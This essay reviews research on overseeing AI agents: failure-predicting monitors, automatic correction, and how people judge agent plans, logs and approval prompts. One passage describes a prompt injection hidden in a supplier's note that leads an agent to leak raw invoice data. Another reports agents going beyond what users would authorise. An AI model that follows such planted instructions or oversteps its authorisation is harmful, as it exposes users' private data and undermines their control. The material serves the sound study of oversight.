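For about 78% of the measured time, the agent was working while the person waited. Someone who does other work in the meantime would gain less from shorter reruns and lose more from each interruption. But the model counts only time, so it leaves out a main reason to check, which is to prevent mistakes that a rerun can't undo. If the agent is about to pay the wrong Ana, asking for confirmation after the payment would be too late to prevent the mistake, however quickly the agent could redo the step.

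*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends putting checkpoints before serious changes that are hard to reverse, and at points of high uncertainty. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, they asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

### Whether stepping in would help

The cost rule assumes that catching a failure prevents a loss. That is reasonable when a developer can fix or discard the patch, but less safe when a program corrects the agent whenever a failure is predicted. Some runs will fail even after a correction, and a correction can cause a run that was going well to fail.

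Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a rule that counts both effects. If $p$ is the share of runs that fail without correction, $r$ the share of those that correction rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it spoils, the success rate changes by

$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

Correction helps only when $p>d/(r+d)$, where $p$ is the fraction of runs that would fail without correction, $r$ is the fraction of those failing runs it rescues, and $d$ is the fraction of successful runs it spoils. If it rescues 20% of failing runs and spoils 20% of successful ones, it helps only when the agent fails more than half the time.

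A small model trained to predict failure achieved an AUROC of 0.94. When it raised an alarm, a program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On questions that required facts from several documents, these interventions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to at most 38.5%. They lowered the success rate of another agent, GLM-4.7, by 0 to 4 percentage points. The predictions were accurate for both agents, but correction disrupted MiniMax-M2.1 more.

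Vasudev and colleagues suggest running a trial on 50 tasks, with and without correction, before deploying a system that corrects the agent. In a trial with household tasks, correction turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures. At those rates, correction helps overall only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so they could expect a gain, and in the full test correction raised the success rate by 2.8 points. But only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded without correction, so a trial of this size gives a very rough estimate of how often correction does harm.

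Two runs with the same chance of failure can need different treatment. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) returned agents to the same point in a household task and compared letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, and quitting. Among situations with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the risk score couldn't distinguish between the two groups.

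Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions. Zhang and colleagues chose the best thresholds again after recalibrating, so only the order of the estimates mattered, and Platt scaling preserves that order. Recalibration would correct the problem in the example of the agent that reports 8%, because there the threshold stays at 12.5% while the estimates change.

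Training the monitor on a different target did help. The researchers kept the same inputs and kind of model but replaced the label "this run failed" with the measured value of handing over. This cut the average shortfall from the best available choice from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1. In a live test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model, a controller trained this way handed over 35% of tasks and 45% succeeded, compared with 48% and 37% for a controller that acted on failure risk. The gains were small on mathematics and document questions, where the only available help was having the same model recheck its answer.

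Shi and Assunção (2026) distinguish three causes of coding agent failure in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* If the task is too hard for any model, the agent should stop or call a person. If the model is too weak, a stronger one should take over. If this particular attempt went wrong, the same model can try again.

Their failure predictors, trained on the records of unfinished runs, could not tell these cases apart and had an AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same task reached 0.92 without using the run. Adding the record to the task's difficulty and the identity of the model did not measurably improve the predictions.

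Retrying could help. In a separate data set of repeated attempts by two older models, 42% of the variation in results came from differences between attempts by the same model at the same task. But an alarm that mostly goes off on hard tasks prompts retries where they are least likely to work. Such an alarm can still save money. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a system that restarted unpromising runs and used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens, while flagging 5% of successful runs by mistake.

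### Correcting an agent at every step

To learn where a correction helps, one would need to know what would have happened at every step, including those where no alarm sounded. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured this directly. They took 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on tasks with simulated apps (AppWorld), household chores (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). At every step except the last, they tried four kinds of automatic correction:

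- The agent's own model reflects on its progress towards the goal.
- A critic inspects the work so far and may propose a better next step.
- A stronger model chooses the next action.
- An adviser compares the run with a list of the agent's past failures and suggests what to do.

Each correction added one message to the agent's instructions, and the agent then continued to the end. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings. If $S(\tau)$ is the score of the original run $\tau$ and $S(\tau^{m,t})$ its score after correction $m$ at step $t$, the effect of the correction is

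$$\Delta_m(\tau,t)=S(\tau^{m,t})-S(\tau)$$

The researchers also computed 14 measures of uncertainty at each step, such as token probabilities and the model's answer when asked whether its own step was right. On AppWorld, a classifier that combined all 14 measures detected failing runs with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen.

The same measures were nearly useless for choosing the step at which to give guidance. Within each failed run, Li and colleagues ranked the steps by uncertainty and by how much the adviser's guidance helped there. The best measure, the model's judgement of its own step, had a median correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched and 0 that they were unrelated. It picked the best step for guidance more often than chance, but for Gemma it was also one of the weakest measures for detecting failure.

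In runs that a correction could rescue, the most helpful place to correct was around the middle, but the first step that a judge marked as wrong usually came in the last third. Finding the agent's mistake is therefore not enough to decide when to correct the agent either. The best step also depended on which of the four kinds of correction was used.

On AppWorld, where a task either succeeds or fails, every kind of correction made at a random step caused some originally successful runs to fail. The most harmful kind for each model turned about 14% of Gemma's successes and 32% of Qwen's into failures.

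### Learning the value of a correction

Li and colleagues used the measured effects to train a monitor called VoS, short for "value of steering", their term for automatic correction. For each step it estimates the average effect of a correction there, given the uncertainty measures $u_1,\dots,u_T$ seen so far:

$$V_m(\tau,t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_m(\tau,t)\mid u_1,\dots,u_T\big]$$

Suppose the estimates for four steps are 0.02, 0.11, 0.05 and −0.04. In a finished run, VoS returns to the second step, which has the highest estimate, only if 0.11 reaches a threshold. It then adds the adviser's guidance there and lets the agent continue. During a live run, later estimates aren't available yet, so VoS corrects the agent at the first step whose estimate reaches the threshold.

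The threshold limits how many successful runs VoS disturbs. For every successful training run, the researchers recorded the highest estimate at any step. To disturb at most 10% of these runs, for example, they set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the recorded values. They tried limits between 5% and 30% and kept the one with the best results in training.

This limit resembles CURA's limit on false alarms but lacks CURA's statistical guarantee, because the researchers refitted the monitor after setting the threshold. It restricts how many good runs receive a correction, but not how much damage each correction does. Removing the limit reduced the gain in nine of the 12 combinations of benchmark, model and timing.

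| Benchmark and model | No correction | VoS, after the run | VoS, during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

The figures are percentages of tasks completed, except for WebShop, where they measure how well the purchase matched the request. VoS improved all 12 results, by 7.8 points on average. Qwen's two household-task results account for nearly half of the total gain, and without them the average was 4.9 points. By comparison, correcting every run once lowered Qwen's AppWorld score by 9.9 points.

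Some of the gain came from giving the agent another try. An agent that goes back to an earlier step and continues can get a different result even without any message. Li and colleagues measured this effect and subtracted it. Gemma's gain on finished household runs fell from 10.7 points to 5.0, and Qwen's gain during live AppWorld runs disappeared.

Training the monitor on measured effects still worked better than training it to predict failure. With corrections to finished runs, Gemma completed 73.4% of the AppWorld tasks when the monitor was trained on measured effects and 69.3% when the same monitor was trained to predict failure. It completed 69.0% without any corrections. The measured effects are hard to collect because a team would have to rerun its own agent from every step, with each kind of correction it might use. The team would also need token probabilities.

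No people took part in this study. Models wrote every correction, and the researchers measured the extra computation but not the demand on anyone's attention. A developer who received the same alert might look at a sound run and leave it alone, avoiding the harm that automatic messages caused, but might also approve a failing run after a quick glance.

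## How people judge agents' actions when shown plans, logs and warnings

An agent can show a person its plan, a log of its steps, the assumptions it made or the likely consequences of its next action. Any of these might help the person catch mistakes, or might only make them more confident. To find out which, researchers have to record how often people accept incorrect work and how often they accept correct work. If a display lowers both rates equally, it has made people more suspicious but no better at telling correct work from incorrect work.

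Most studies of how people judge agents' actions vary the evidence people see, such as a log or a list of assumptions, rather than a calibrated probability of success. They can show whether that evidence helps, but not whether a statement like "40% likely to work" would. Two studies did vary the stated confidence, one using an AI system that places puzzle pieces and the other a simulated robot.

### Confident judgements of flawed code

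Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a flaw that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a flaw that the checks missed, like the login patch that passes its tests but locks Ana out. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They knew that the supplied checks covered only basic functions.

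Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent flaws (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent flaw remained (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the flaw than when they had not (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first half of the session, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second).

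Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the flaw and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen participants fixed one silent flaw and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But they gave these ratings after finishing, and finding a bug may make a person feel thorough. Participants also took longer on tasks where they fixed the flaw (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but part of that time went into the repair.

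Most participants did check the code. The table follows the 71 tasks with a silent flaw from the first extra check to the repair.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognised the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more flaws without a targeted check. The biggest drop is from checking anything to checking something relevant. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code" would not. A hint about refunds would probably have helped more than a general warning to be careful.

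After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done in a fuller evaluation. The share of silent flaws they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, perhaps partly through practice, while their average confidence barely changed. Visible failures may also have made people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

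People also often miss errors in much smaller pieces of code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, programmers accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw, and their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 both when they were right and when they were wrong.

One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Of the programmers who saw a correct assertion about it, 92% recognised it as correct. Only 10% of those who saw an incorrect assertion noticed that it would reject the right answer if a shared number appeared twice in the first list. Programmers who spotted an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97.

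In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements and got seven of those 12 wrong, compared with four of the other 38.

Adding explanations to some assertions gave no overall benefit, even when the explanations were accurate. Low-quality explanations that left out a condition the assertion tested made programmers less accurate but more confident. An agent's summary of its own work can easily have the same fault, since it may omit whatever the agent overlooked.

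### Letting people edit the plan

Checking a plan before the agent acts should be easier than finding a flaw in finished code, because a plan is short and in plain language. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model. The agent worked on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip.

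Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could approve or change each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. For each task, they said whether they trusted the plan and whether they trusted the outcome.

Three of the six original plans were correct and three were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan would be right half the time. Participants who couldn't edit the plans did no better, judging 50% to 51% correctly, and they trusted the flawed plans in 79% to 97% of cases. Participants who could edit the plans also judged 50% correctly.

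However, trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. Without help, the agent completed the credit card task correctly 78% of the time, even though the researchers had marked its plan as flawed. It completed the trip task only 6% of the time, although the plan was correct, because it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

Judgements of the outcome are therefore a fairer test. Participants judged 64% to 66% of outcomes correctly, and being able to edit the plan or approve the actions made no significant difference. The agent failed the currency task every time it worked alone, but about half of the people who saw only the result trusted that result.

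Involvement did change how often the agent succeeded, but not always for the better.

| Task | No involvement | Edit the plan | Approve actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange, flawed plan | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Alarms, correct plan | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip, correct plan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. When people could edit the plan, a few split the step successfully. But editing also made all three correct plans worse, lowering their average quality from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. Approving individual actions helped with the trip because people could reject the wrong itinerary. The differences between the overall averages were not statistically significant.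 People also found the tasks more demanding when they were involved.

A current agent would make fewer bad plans, so people editing its plans would have fewer mistakes to fix and more good plans to spoil. It might also cope better with poor edits, so the size of the harm in this experiment may not apply to current agents.

### Listing requirements and assumptions

A plan describes an agent's intended actions, but a reviewer of finished work also needs to know what assumptions the agent made along the way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, that led to an interface for showing reviewers these assumptions. The agent in the studies, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and logs its steps with screenshots.

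In the first study, people used the ordinary log while the agent worked and could step in at any time. Of 31 completed attempts at three set tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

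The second study compared three summaries of finished runs: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of requirements and assumptions. People caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. People used each design on different tasks, so some of the difference may be because some errors were easier to catch. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages that kind of judgement because it shows the sequence of steps, which can be sensible even when one of the steps was done badly.

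For the third study, the researchers added the list to the full log. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption led to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log, and half of the answers were wrong.

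The table gives each difference as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, with a correction for small samples. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
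| Time per answer when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence, 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The new interface did not help people catch more errors. Judging by the published averages, they found 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because people rejected two right answers with the ordinary log and none with the new interface.

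But people's confidence became a worse guide to whether they had found an error. With the new interface, they were surer when they missed an error (4.82) than when they found one (4.23), while with the ordinary log the two figures were about equal. These effects are very uncertain because the study was small. The 95% interval for the change in confidence ran from 0.01 to 1.88, and the one for the time saved on errors ran from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes no saving.

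The check marks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green check mark. Participants also tended to verify the easiest parts, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

Several people valued the list of assumptions and expected it to be more useful in daily life than in the experiment, which counted only one answer as right. Someone planning a real visit to the aquarium could see that the agent had assumed a non-resident's ticket price and change that assumption.

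### Showing what an approval would lead to

An agent may also stop and ask for approval before a consequential action. Both the point at which it stops and the information it gives the person matter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the report.

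The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces:

- A plain prompt briefly described the next action.
- A detailed prompt also gave the exact file, recipient and other settings.
- A full log added the user's original instructions and every earlier event in order.
- A consequence summary gave the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect.

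In the invoice example, the summary stated that the attachment came from raw invoice data and that sending it would give the auditor that data. The summary didn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the effect with the instructions. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, for 960 in total.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
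|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Of the results on evidence displays here, this one most clearly suggests that people can catch more errors. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and it is uncertain whether organising those facts helped further. After adjusting for the type and length of the task and other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the summary lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). When the harm depended on several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each interface, perhaps because one sentence can't explain a long chain of steps.

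Harmless requests would be far more common in ordinary use, so even a small drop in their approval rate could mean many more refusals. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful and people approve both kinds at the rates in the table. Replacing the plain prompt with the consequence summary would prevent about 31 harmful approvals and add about 580 refusals of harmless requests. The extra refusals could be justified if a harmful action leaks private data, but may not be if it only wastes a few minutes. People who rarely see a harmful request may also read less carefully than these volunteers did.

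Participants' confidence in their decisions had a better Brier score with the summary (0.143) than with the plain prompt (0.210), mostly because they made better decisions rather than because they could better tell which decisions were wrong. If they had always given their group's actual accuracy as their confidence, 68% with the plain prompt and 81% with the summary, the scores would have been 0.216 and 0.155. The skill score, which measures improvement relative to that baseline, therefore rose only from about 0.03 to 0.08.

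The experiment used only accurate summaries. The researchers recommend testing wrong or incomplete ones next, because a reviewer who relies on a summary may not open the events behind it. The misleading check marks in the Magentic-UI study are a reason to take that risk seriously.

Previews can matter to people even when the agent makes no mistakes. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. They tended to regret delegating a task when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result as successful. They complained that the agent had gone beyond what they would have authorised. These are self-reports, so they can't show whether a preview would have helped the students find mistakes.

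### Changing the stated confidence

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) varied how certain an AI system sounded about an action. In their puzzle, a person who knows the target pattern describes a piece, and the AI system chooses from 24 similar pieces. "The pink spiral piece" might fit two of them, just as "Ana" might fit two people in an address book.

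The study used recorded games between people and GPT-4.1, an older model. Each of 210 new participants saw a series of the model's moves under one of five conditions. For each move, they said whether they would accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Hedges in the study expressed uncertainty in words rather than as a percentage.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap |
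|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| Message and exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. An exact description of the move helped because they could compare it with their instruction. Adding hedges when the move was wrong helped further, and people then judged moves about as well as those who could see the board.

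The researchers used the known answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, so a hedge always meant the move was wrong. No real product could place hedges that accurately. Like the code highlights taken from other programmers' corrections, these hedges show what nearly perfect information could achieve.

To produce realistic hedges, the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge whenever its probabilities were spread over many pieces. Participants noticed these hedges just as much as the accurate ones, rating the model's apparent confidence at 57 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 59 for the accurate hedges and 86 for the description alone. But the model's confidence was no better than chance on the moves in this study (AUROC 0.5). The hedges made people reject many more right moves and only a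 few more wrong ones, which erased about half of the description's benefit.

Part of the problem is that the model often showed little uncertainty when it was wrong. In separate tests, adding lookalike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely increased the stated uncertainty. The model often shifted most of the probability to the wrong piece instead of dividing it between the lookalikes.

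Poor hedges would harm people's judgments even more if the agent were reliable. Only 36% of the moves in this study were right, so general suspicion often led to the right choice. At the acceptance rates in the table, people would have made the right choice about 56% of the time with the description alone and 54% with the model's hedges added. If 90% of the moves had been right, the figures would have been 75% and 59%. However, the participants judged recordings, and in a live game a hedge might also have prompted a clearer instruction that corrected the move.

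In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) directly observed how 155 people guided a simulated robot across a map with hidden craters. Participants could steer the robot themselves, let it drive, switch between the two at any time, or abandon the task. Driving into a crater ended the task.

Before some tasks, participants received a report rating the robot's confidence in reaching the goal on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, the rating was based on 100 simulations of the robot driving itself through the task's map. For others, the program picked the rating at random. All participants also did some tasks without a report.

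People failed significantly less often with the informed reports than with no reports. They also abandoned more tasks when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures were tasks they gave up. Giving up could still be sensible, because the experiment penalised a failure more than an early stop. The informed reports did not significantly change people's ratings of their trust in the robot, but they did lead people to steer more themselves when the stated confidence was low and to let the robot drive more when it was high.

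They also tended to follow the reports whether or not these were accurate. Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their comparison of failure rates, so the study doesn't show how much harm those reports did. Participants did not know which kind of report they were getting, just as someone trying a new coding agent can't know at first whether "90% confident" reflects its actual chance of success.
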